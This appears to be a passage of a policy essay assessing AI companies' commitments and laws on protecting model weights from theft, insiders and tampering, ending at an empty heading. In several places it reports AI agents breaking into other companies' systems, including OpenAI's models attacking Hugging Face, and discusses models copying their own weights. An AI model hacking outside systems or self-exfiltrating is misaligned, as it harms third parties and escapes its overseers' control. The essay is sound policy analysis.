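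Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, objected that the commitments were vague about accountability, enforcement and deadlines. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported a related complaint from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher. He said the fourth commitment's language on rewards for reporting flaws was so loose that a programme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. The same reasoning applies to the phrase "appropriately secure environment".

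None of these five critiques accuses the companies of neglecting security or insider threats in favour of proprietary information. That criticism is hard to trace but could still be right, so it is worth checking against the text of the commitments.

### The literal charge and a narrower one

The text of the 2023 White House commitments covers both cyberattacks and insider threats. The heading of the third commitment mentions cybersecurity and insider threats, and two of its three detailed requirements, on access and detection, are mainly about insiders. The July preamble also says companies have a duty to protect their models "against cyber and insider threats", and links this duty to preventing misuse and protecting national security.

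The companies and the government were already discussing cybersecurity. According to Ee and O'Brien, officials had briefed leading laboratories on it. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archived copy of the July announcement, describes a White House meeting on cyber threats that the companies had requested.

A narrower version of this criticism is much better supported. The September document omits the preamble, so the companies that signed it accepted the same duty to protect weights without the statement connecting that duty to society and national security. It still mentions security, but its only explicit standard for how much to provide is the protection a company gives its own intellectual property.

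This standard is too low whenever a theft would hurt other people more than the company. Suppose losing a model would cost its developer $500 million and everyone else $5 billion. A new control costs $40 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to 3%. The expected yearly savings would be:

For the company: 2% × $500 million = $10 million

For everyone, including the company: 2% × $5.5 billion = $110 million

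A company that considered only the value of its property would reject this control, although society as a whole would gain $70 million a year from it. The numbers are invented, but Sella Nevo gives the same gap between private and public losses as a reason for government help with SL5.

An old model also loses commercial value faster than it becomes less dangerous. A version without safety training might be worth no more to a competitor than the ordinary model but be far more useful to a terrorist. A company could follow the commitment exactly and still guard the old model less each month, or protect the version without safety training no better than the ordinary one.

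*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes the better standard of matching a company's security to the abilities and safeguards of its most dangerous internal models. Under that rule, protection would increase when a model became better at hacking or designing weapons, even if its commercial value had not changed. The companies could have promised this in 2023 without listing any technical measures.

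### Threats the promise leaves out

The promise is fairly strong on the most obvious threat, someone copying an unreleased model, and much weaker on almost everything else:

| Threat | Does the third commitment cover it? |
|---|---|
| An outsider copies unreleased weights | Yes, but with no required level of protection |
| An employee copies unreleased weights | Yes, explicitly |
| Someone steals a closed model already on sale | Unclear |
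| Someone steals weights from a cloud provider or contractor | Unclear |
| Someone tampers with a model | Not mentioned, though access limits would help |
| A competitor distils a model from its answers | No |
| Someone steals unpublished training methods | No |
| An AI agent copies its own weights | Not mentioned |

The omission of training methods is awkward because companies were supposed to protect weights as they protect their trade secrets, which include those methods. This standard assumes that companies already protect their trade secrets well, but a hacker had stolen technical details from OpenAI only months before it signed. A company that protects its trade secrets badly can protect its weights equally badly and still meet this part of the commitment.

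In the first commitment, companies promise to pay significant attention during testing to whether models can "self-replicate". But the third commitment, which covers access to the weights, refers to people with a "job function". It has no rule for what a company should do if a test shows that a model already working on its systems can copy itself.

Some of these omissions are understandable. Companies in 2023 did not have AI agents that could break into another company's network, and distillation is a problem mainly for models whose answers customers can buy. RAND's security levels didn't exist until 2024, so the companies could not have promised to reach SL3 or SL4. But they could still have named the attackers they meant to stop, such as criminal groups or foreign intelligence services.

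### The case for the commitments

The best reply to the narrower charge is that commercial and public interests overlap heavily. Security that keeps out a competitor's spy also keeps out a terrorist. Fist noted that companies had an obvious financial reason to protect models that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. RAND gave both commercial and public reasons in 2024, calling weights an AI company's "crown jewels" and warning that a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

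This reply works for the first, cheaper layers of security, which a company should want for its own sake. Defences against the most capable states are expensive and slow down research, so the reply is weaker there. RAND warned that adequate security might require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. A promise to treat weights like other valuable property gives them little reason to invest that much.

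Supporters also argued that the commitments were only a beginning. Paul Scharre, then a vice-president at CNAS, called them "a valuable first step" but said they had to lead to binding regulations. Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see how a rule might work. Nonnecke thought voluntary commitments might be the strongest measures possible in the United States, where party politics often blocks new laws. She warned that courts might strike down laws forcing companies to disclose information, because such laws could violate the companies' right to free speech.

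The flexibility of "appropriately secure" is useful because the standard can rise as attackers improve, whereas a detailed list of controls from July 2023 would have looked dated by now. It would be more useful if someone outside the company could judge what had become appropriate, but the White House created no process for doing so. Morar and Trivedi wanted interim reports, independent audits and agreed consequences for companies that missed their own standards. Fist asked for ways for companies to prove they had done enough, because security measures that look adequate on paper may not work in practice.

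A third defence is that precise promises could help attackers. Wang and colleagues, who used public evidence to score the signatories, gave them an average of only 17% for weight security. They acknowledge that companies may have security reasons for keeping their practices private, but think companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security. Naming a class of attacker, as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 standard in 2025, is a good example. A foreign intelligence service learns little from reading that a company doesn't yet claim to stop it.

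### Meta's right to give its weights away

Meta signed the commitments in the same week that it published the weights of Llama 2, a family of language models. AGORA's copy of the July announcement says it is vital that weights be "released only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta intended to release Llama 2, so the release does not appear to conflict with this wording.

Scharre called this line "a gaping hole in the voluntary commitments". He pointed out that an uncensored version of a Llama 2 model had appeared online within a day of the release. Fist similarly argued that if companies may publish frontier weights, many of their other safety promises lose much of their value.

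The requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because it appears in the announcement but not in the third commitment itself, which mentions only "unsanctioned release". A company can also meet it by considering the risks and then publishing anyway. Ee and O'Brien noted that the companies gave no details about how they would decide. This was unsurprising, since the companies disagreed about open models. Supporters said openness made developers more accountable and let more people look for flaws, while opponents worried about misuse. Both sides also had business reasons for their views.

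Protecting weights from theft while leaving their owner free to release them makes sense if weights are treated as property. It is much harder to justify if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them, because those people get the same file either way, and downloading it is easier than stealing it.

Llama 2 was a poor test of the rule because it was weaker than GPT-4 and so fell outside the July definition. The September definition would cover a Meta model more powerful than the company's previous best, even if it was weaker than other companies' leading models. Meta would have to guard the model's weights until release, but could then publish them after considering the risks.

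Guarding the weights for those few months would still be worthwhile, because it would give Meta time to test the model, remove dangerous material from its training data or decide not to publish it. Meta had reason to value the choice of whether to publish, since someone had posted the weights of its first LLaMA models online five months before it signed the commitments.

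## Did companies keep the 2023 commitment?

Nobody outside the companies can say for certain whether they kept their promise to protect model weights, because the White House created no process for checking. Wang and colleagues therefore looked in the companies' own public documents for evidence that they had kept each of their eight commitments. On weight security, eleven of the sixteen companies had published nothing that met the team's criteria.

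### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

The team split the text of the commitments into 30 short requirements, called indicators. It scored sixteen companies on each one, which gave 480 yes-or-no answers. A company got a yes if the team found a public document from the company showing that it met the requirement, and a no if the documents were too vague or the team found none.

The researchers scored companies using only what the companies had deliberately published by December 31, 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and safety policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose. They used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed, and checked the pages it found. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship.

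Two members of the team scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. All four authors then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. About 53% of the final answers were yes. If both scorers had answered at random in that proportion, they would have agreed about half the time:

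0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50

Their actual agreement was therefore only about halfway between guesswork and perfection:

(0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51

The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in companies' documents. Discussion probably corrected some mistakes, but a borderline score could easily have been different.

### What counted as protecting the weights

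Three of the 30 indicators concern weight security. The team's criteria for them were:

| Indicator | What a company had to show | What did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices | It has security controls that specifically protect model weights | General good practice in cloud security or cybersecurity |
| Insider threat detection | It runs a detection programme that covers its models or AI services | No exclusions stated |
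| Limited access | Only authorised staff who need the weights for their role can reach them | Limits on access to data or code |

To earn points under these criteria, a company had to say that its security measures covered its own model weights. Cohere said it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to employees who needed it for their role, but it got no point because it didn't mention weights. Inflection got no point for restricting access to data and code. IBM sold relevant security services to its customers but scored zero on all three criteria because it didn't clearly say that it used those services for its own Granite models.

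The criteria are lenient about quality. The White House text requires a "robust" insider-threat programme, but a company could earn the point by disclosing that it had a programme, without showing that it was robust. The team deliberately set a minimum standard because the White House had never explained what would be sufficient.

The scoring team doesn't seem to have applied the criteria evenly. It gave Google the access point for limiting access to staff with a business need, but that reason doesn't mention weights, and neither did Cohere's statement. Without that point, the average for weight security would be about two percentage points lower.

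### Eight points out of 48

Five companies earned all the points for weight security:

| Company | Cybersecurity practices | Insider threat detection | Limited access | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| The other eleven | None | None | None | 0 of 33 |
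| Total | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 of 48 |

The average is therefore:

8 ÷ 48 ≈ 17%

This was the lowest result of the eight commitments. The next lowest, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, was 34%. Across all eight, OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

Anthropic was the only company to disclose an insider risk programme, which it listed in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also described controls specifically for weights, including a rule that two people must approve certain actions. It did not get the point for restricting access to weights because the policy discussed access management tools without saying that they were used for this purpose. OpenAI described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including weights. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators overall but missed the one for insider threat detection.

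### Why the published versions disagree

Wang and colleagues published the study in the proceedings of a conference on AI ethics in October 2025, two months after the preprint. Its average for weight security is 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results section. The explanation is almost certainly Palantir, a data analysis company. The preprint's detailed table gives Palantir all three points by default, because the team didn't consider it a developer of frontier models, although elsewhere the team lists it among the companies with zero. Adding those points gives the higher figure:

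(8 + 3) ÷ 48 ≈ 22.9%

The 17% figure is better, because Palantir had disclosed nothing to earn the points. Leaving Palantir out would be fairer still, and would give eight points out of 45, or about 18%.

The overall average for all eight commitments also varies, from 52.3% in the preprint to two different figures in the conference version, where Wang and colleagues give 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. Palantir's three points account for more than half of the difference between 52.3% and 53.3%. Weight security still comes last, even at 22.9%.

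Palantir's case shows a larger problem with comparing the commitments. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Half of the companies didn't make models that produce either, and they got nearly all of their points for it by default. By contrast, most companies with few weights to protect got zero for weight security. The gap between the best and worst results therefore partly reflects how the team scored companies to which a promise hardly applied.

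### Silence is not a broken promise

The companies never promised to report how they protect weights, so a company with excellent protection could say nothing about it, score zero and still have kept its commitment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they judged public evidence because the companies had made their promises in public and had spoken in favour of transparency.

They reply to the argument for secrecy that at least one company met each of the three indicators. If Anthropic can disclose that it has an insider risk programme, other companies can probably do the same without helping a thief. This is convincing for such basic facts, from which a competent spy would learn almost nothing new, but less convincing for the details that would show whether a programme works.

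A zero should also make an outsider slightly less confident that the company has the protection, because a company without a good programme has to stay silent or lie, while a company with one can choose whether to mention it. How much less confident depends on how many well-protected companies prefer to say nothing.

Some companies also had less to protect. By the end of 2024, Meta, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI had published the weights of the flagship models that the team examined, so they had only their unreleased models left to guard.

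The average looks quite different for the companies most likely to hold valuable secret weights. At the end of 2024, six signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They earned all eight points:

The six members: 8 ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

The other ten companies: 0 ÷ 30 = 0%

Even 44% is a poor score, since a company could earn full marks with a few sentences. But 44% is a better measure than 17% of how much the public knew about the companies whose weights thieves would most want to steal.

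### A yes proves little about security

Anthropic earned a point for its insider programme, but the yes-or-no score records only that the programme exists, not how well it protects the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which the company activated a few months after the period the study covers, did not aim to stop employees who could obtain access to the weights.

The method also excludes some of the most relevant evidence of a broken promise, because it relies on company documents and no company would publish such evidence about itself. In May 2025, Thiergart said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, a practice that is hard to reconcile with the promise of an "appropriately secure environment". But she named no company, so nobody can say whether a signatory was responsible or whether the promise covered those weights.

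Eight of the sixteen companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, but Wang and colleagues sometimes disagreed with them. For example, Meta claimed that it had met the promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. The researchers wanted evidence that it had also shared information that wasn't public. They also quoted an assurance about "prioritizing cybersecurity safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased models", which repeats the third commitment almost word for word and gives no evidence that the company has done anything.

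### What other reviews found

In 2024, a year after the first companies signed, the publication Transformer called companies' adherence to the commitments "patchy". Its review did not cover weight security or insiders. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher it interviewed, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often in a weak form. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said companies had "the trappings of really responsible AI development" but not much of the follow-through.

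One of its findings does bear on weights. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments explicitly mention this danger. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which might emerge before self-copying. Wang and colleagues later found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every kind of risk the commitments listed. A company that doesn't test for self-copying is less likely to know that it needs to protect its weights from its own models.

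The two reviews also conflict on OpenAI's programme for rewarding people who find flaws. Transformer reported that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models, contrary to the commitment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the same commitment, saying that it had expanded the programme to include model issues. OpenAI may have changed its rules between the two reviews, or the reviewers may have understood the rules differently. Either way, one review's finding that a company kept a commitment does not settle the question, even when the evidence is public.

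In the same year, Melissa Heikkila, reporting for MIT Technology Review, asked the seven original signatories directly about their commitments, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on safety testing, marking AI-generated content and investment in research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting. Asking companies can uncover work they haven't published, but their answers are unverified.

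The December 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks by Stelling, Murray and colleagues can't show whether companies became more or less secure after 2024, because it used different criteria and a different set of companies.

### Which scores would change today

Anthropic would probably gain the access point it missed in 2024, since it has now described its approval rule for access to the weights. That would give it full marks and raise the average for all sixteen companies only slightly:

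9 ÷ 48 ≈ 19%

Anthropic's point for insider threats would need new evidence. The team based it on an older version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic removed the lists of required controls from the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's later security reports would probably be enough to keep the point. But a company could lose a point this way by rewriting a document, without changing its security.

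OpenAI's score is harder to predict. Its reported hiring from the CIA suggests that it has some kind of insider-threat programme, but the study doesn't count press coverage, so OpenAI would earn a point only if it had described the programme itself. That would raise the average to ten points out of 48, or 21%. The press account of Meta's restricted building wouldn't earn Meta a point either.

The average might still be around 20%, even though Anthropic and OpenAI have each moved many engineers to security work since 2024. A score based on three yes-or-no answers can't capture most of that effort.

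### What the researchers would change

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. If companies had promised, for example, to let no more than 20 people copy the full weights and to have an outside auditor confirm the number, it would be fairly easy to tell whether they had kept the promise. The team suggests putting such details in an appendix to keep the main text readable for the public.

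The researchers also want commitments to fit each company's business. The White House did this in 2024, when it obtained promises about sexual images made or shared without consent and gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different services. If the 2023 commitment on weights had been tailored this way, the researchers would not have had to decide how to score Palantir.

Finally, they want the public to be able to verify what companies do. They suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists what it has done for each promise. For the first seven companies, that report would have been due in January 2024. It could also show which measures were new, since a company may have planned its security improvements before it signed. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments alongside the steps it has taken, but note that the page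 doesn't prove those steps are sufficient.

For most of the commitments, a good report would do much to show whether a company complied, because outsiders can test a public model or look for the label on an image. They can't inspect a company's weight storage, so a report on weight security would also need an independent auditor's findings.

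## Have later promises and laws closed the gaps?

Since July 2023, governments have arranged or passed at least nine more sets of promises or rules that could affect how AI companies protect their weights. Five are voluntary. The other four have or had legal force, but President Trump revoked one in January 2025, and another does not take effect until January 2027.

The later promises and laws differ so much in length and purpose that it helps to compare them on the same five points: whether the text mentions insiders, whether it specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop, whether it covers tampering with a model as well as copying it, whether anyone outside the company must check the protection, and what penalty a company faces if it falls short. The 2023 commitment on weights clearly addresses only the first.

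### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments arranged the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. A few more joined later. The signatories included xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company now called Z.AI, none of which had signed the White House commitments.

The Seoul text repeats the heading of the 2023 commitment on weights word for word, including its mention of insider threats. But it leaves out the three sentences of explanation that followed, including the promises to limit access by job function and to run a detection programme.

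In exchange, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep them below that limit. The measures were to include "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own limit.

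Most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 appeared after the Seoul promise. The frameworks were often vague, but they gave outsiders something to read and criticise, which the 2023 commitment on weights had not done. The Seoul text doesn't name any attackers or mention tampering. Companies must explain how outsiders help to check their work, "if at all", so a company can comply by saying that outsiders play no part. There is no penalty for companies that break the promise.

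### Handing models to the government

In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for reviewing powerful models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires this access to come with "appropriate" safeguards covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.

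Those protections address a danger the review creates. Officials and contractors who work with a model are new potential insiders, and any machine the government uses for testing is a new place to steal it from. The order sets no requirements for the company's own offices and data centres, where the weights are kept before and after the review.

The order also covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would apparently not qualify, although its theft could be just as dangerous.

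A company faces no penalty for staying out, and the order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This might deter some thieves, but the priority would not cover an employee who copies the weights without AI's help. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose model leaked during a review could not sue the government for breaking the order.

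Companies that stay out may still face consequences. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned that companies that decline could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, goes further, arguing that the administration has already used export controls against Anthropic and that this is an implicit threat to every developer. If so, the government can put heavy pressure on companies without a rule that anyone could read or challenge.

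### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies had a review framework ready by August 4, when officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported the same day in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from people familiar with the discussions. According to Fortune, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. During the review, the models would have to stay in high-security environments that log access in detail. If these reports are accurate, the framework would require some of the protections RAND recommends against insiders, including a company's own staff.

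The protection would not last long, however. Take a company that uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it. A 30-day review would cover only a quarter of that time:

30 days ÷ 120 days = 25%

Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Early copies and versions without safety training would therefore stay under the companies' ordinary security, although they may be among the most useful to a thief.

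Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Some details would help a thief, but the government could probably publish which kinds of attacker the secure environments should stop, as Anthropic does for its own weights, and who checks that they work.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, which matters for theft only until the developer publishes the weights.

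### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal and external reviews, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

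The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another. Much of it appears in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). It asks each company for four layers of control:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's operating teams | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use |
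| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems |
| 3 | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess the same controls from outside |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the others and make sure that problems get fixed |

None of the four layers mentions model weights, theft or insiders. The first lists cybersecurity, along with biosecurity and chemical threats, among the areas in which companies must monitor their models. That covers what a model might do to other people's computers, but doesn't require the company to secure its own.

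The accord does address one threat that the 2023 commitments largely missed. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". OpenAI's agents had done that, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models reached systems outside their tests. A company would break this promise if one of its AI agents broke into the servers that hold the weights, but the accord does not cover an employee copying the same files.

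The accord's most useful addition is its third layer, in which six companies have agreed to let an independent auditor examine whether their controls work. The 2023 commitments required no outside check of a company's security, and the Seoul text made such checks optional. Little more than one added sentence would extend the accord's audits to weights, and the auditor could then run confidential tests that would show whether a company can stop a theft.

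The auditor, though, only checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so a company that set out to stop only amateurs could pass. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the results, so the public might never learn that a company had failed.

Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not the accord. Both run data centres that hold other companies' weights, so the accord leaves out two of the businesses most exposed to weight theft. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, did sign it.

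No one announced a way to enforce the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which Nonnecke had expected to hold companies to their 2023 promises.

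According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described it as a start, while the White House adviser David Sacks treated it as a success in itself. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and could add weight security to them.

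### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

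Shared alerts could help against theft even if the text sets no security standard. Spies who break into one company often try the same method on another, so a warning within a day or two could prevent the theft of the second company's weights. But this works only if the first company notices the intrusion and is willing to tell a competitor. The phrase "where appropriate" lets companies decide whether to allow outside testing.

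### The reporting rule that Trump revoked

The United States briefly had a binding rule on weights. In Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, President Biden directed the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing very powerful models. The initial threshold was a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

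The order required companies to report who owned and possessed the weights and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". They also had to report how they protected the integrity of training "against sophisticated threats". This second requirement covered tampering, and it at least indicated that amateur attackers were not the main concern. Neither requirement mentioned insiders, although a company could hardly have described its protections properly without discussing them.

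The duty was only to report, so a company with weak protection could comply by describing it accurately. But officials would then have known about the weakness and could have compared companies' defences. Nobody outside government could make that comparison then, and that is still true.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a large company, or up to a year in prison. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

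### Europe's security chapter

The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest duty to protect model weights now in force. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. This duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Developers of models on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply.

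"Adequate" is no more precise than the 2023 phrase "appropriately secure". The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still comply and show it by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

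The security chapter requires each company to write down which attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the company must account for its models' current and likely future capabilities. A company could still decide not to defend itself against foreign intelligence services, but it would have to state that decision explicitly and justify it to a regulator.

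An earlier, stricter draft from March 2025 called for companies to reach at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent, and higher levels as models became more dangerous. The final version lets each company set its own goal, which gives companies more flexibility but makes their goals much harder to compare.

The code's list of measures covers several threats that the 2023 commitments left out:

- a register of every device and location that stores a copy of the weights
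- encryption in storage, and protection while the model is running, for example with confidential computing
- background checks for people who have or could get access to the weights
- isolation that makes it harder for a model to copy its own weights
- checks for signs that someone has tampered with the training data
- outside security reviews and simulated attacks

Companies may replace a measure with another that achieves the same purpose. They must keep protecting a closed model after it goes on sale, until they publish the weights or securely delete them, a point the 2023 text left open. They must also tell the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of a serious breach in which someone, or the model itself, copied the weights.

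An exemption could weaken the security commitment, which doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. The reasoning is sensible, but open models catch up with closed ones within about three months on average. If regulators judged capability by a single combined score, the commitment might stop covering a closed model soon after launch, even if that model was still far better than any open model at one dangerous task. The exemption's effect will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets "less capable".

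The Act allowed the Commission to begin enforcing these duties on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement has been possible for only four months, so it is too early to know how hard the Commission will press companies about security. Most of the evidence it collects will be confidential.

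### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

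This line of the law covers copying and modification by both outsiders and insiders. It is broader than the third commitment of 2023, which doesn't mention modification. But the law doesn't set a minimum level of security or require the company to say which attackers it could stop.

The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Ignoring a rule that requires two-person approval for access to the weights, for example, breaks the law only if the company promised to follow that rule. This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. The law partly counters this by requiring a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and explain the change.

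Outside checking is also weak. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them, but the law doesn't require a security audit. Companies may also remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity.

Under the law's definition of an incident, companies must tell the state about unauthorised access to the weights, or their theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government copied a frontier model and used it quietly for research, the company would not have to report the theft to California under this provision. Even if the model were later used in an attack that killed or injured people, the company might never have to report the theft, because nobody may be able to trace the attack to the stolen model.

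California nearly adopted a tougher rule. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and reasonable protection against theft and unsafe modification, including by "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled intruders who stay hidden for a long time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it focused on the largest models without considering whether anyone used them in risky settings.

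The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to protect against unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors", and to report a theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that closely follow California's law. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. The act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

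Courts or Congress could still block either law. In a December 2025 executive order, the President told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Duball notes that members of Congress have repeatedly tried to override such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to comply for now.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

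Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would move oversight away from the intelligence agencies. She told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Transformer reports that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

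The power to block a release doesn't protect weights by itself. A company may store a model for months while it waits for approval, and the weights can be stolen during that time. Blocking a model could make its weights more attractive to thieves, because stealing them would be the only way to get the model. Any approval system therefore needs a security rule that applies from training onwards. Evaluators inside the companies would be better placed to enforce this rule, since they could see who has access to the weights and whether the controls work, but each evaluator would also be a potential insider threat.

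### The case for voluntary promises

The clearest advantage of voluntary promises over laws is speed. The companies signed the White House accord 75 days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. In that time, AI models went from writing short passages of text to breaking into other companies' networks.

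The comparison makes voluntary promises look a little better than they are, because a one-page text with no security standard is easier to agree on than a law. Binding rules can also be quick when the government already has the legal power. Biden's reporting duty took only months to set up, and his administration was collecting reports by early 2024. The duty also ended in a day, whereas legislators would have had to vote to repeal a statute.

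Supporters also value flexibility. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's report on AI, according to Duball. The report had come out less than two years earlier, in December 2024. A law that required specific security products could become outdated just as quickly. Europe addresses this by putting a general duty in the law and the details in a code, which experts can revise without a new vote. The drawback is that companies can more easily negotiate away details outside the law, as the loss of the SL3 requirement between drafts shows.

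Companies may be franker with officials if they don't expect their weaknesses to be made public. That is a good reason to keep reports confidential, but not to make reporting optional. Biden's order, for example, required companies to report to the government, not to the public.

Critics of regulation also fear that officials will misuse their powers. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the August framework to Fortune as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". But that framework is voluntary, and published laws with rights of appeal would protect companies from arbitrary treatment better than unwritten pressure does.

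### The case for binding rules

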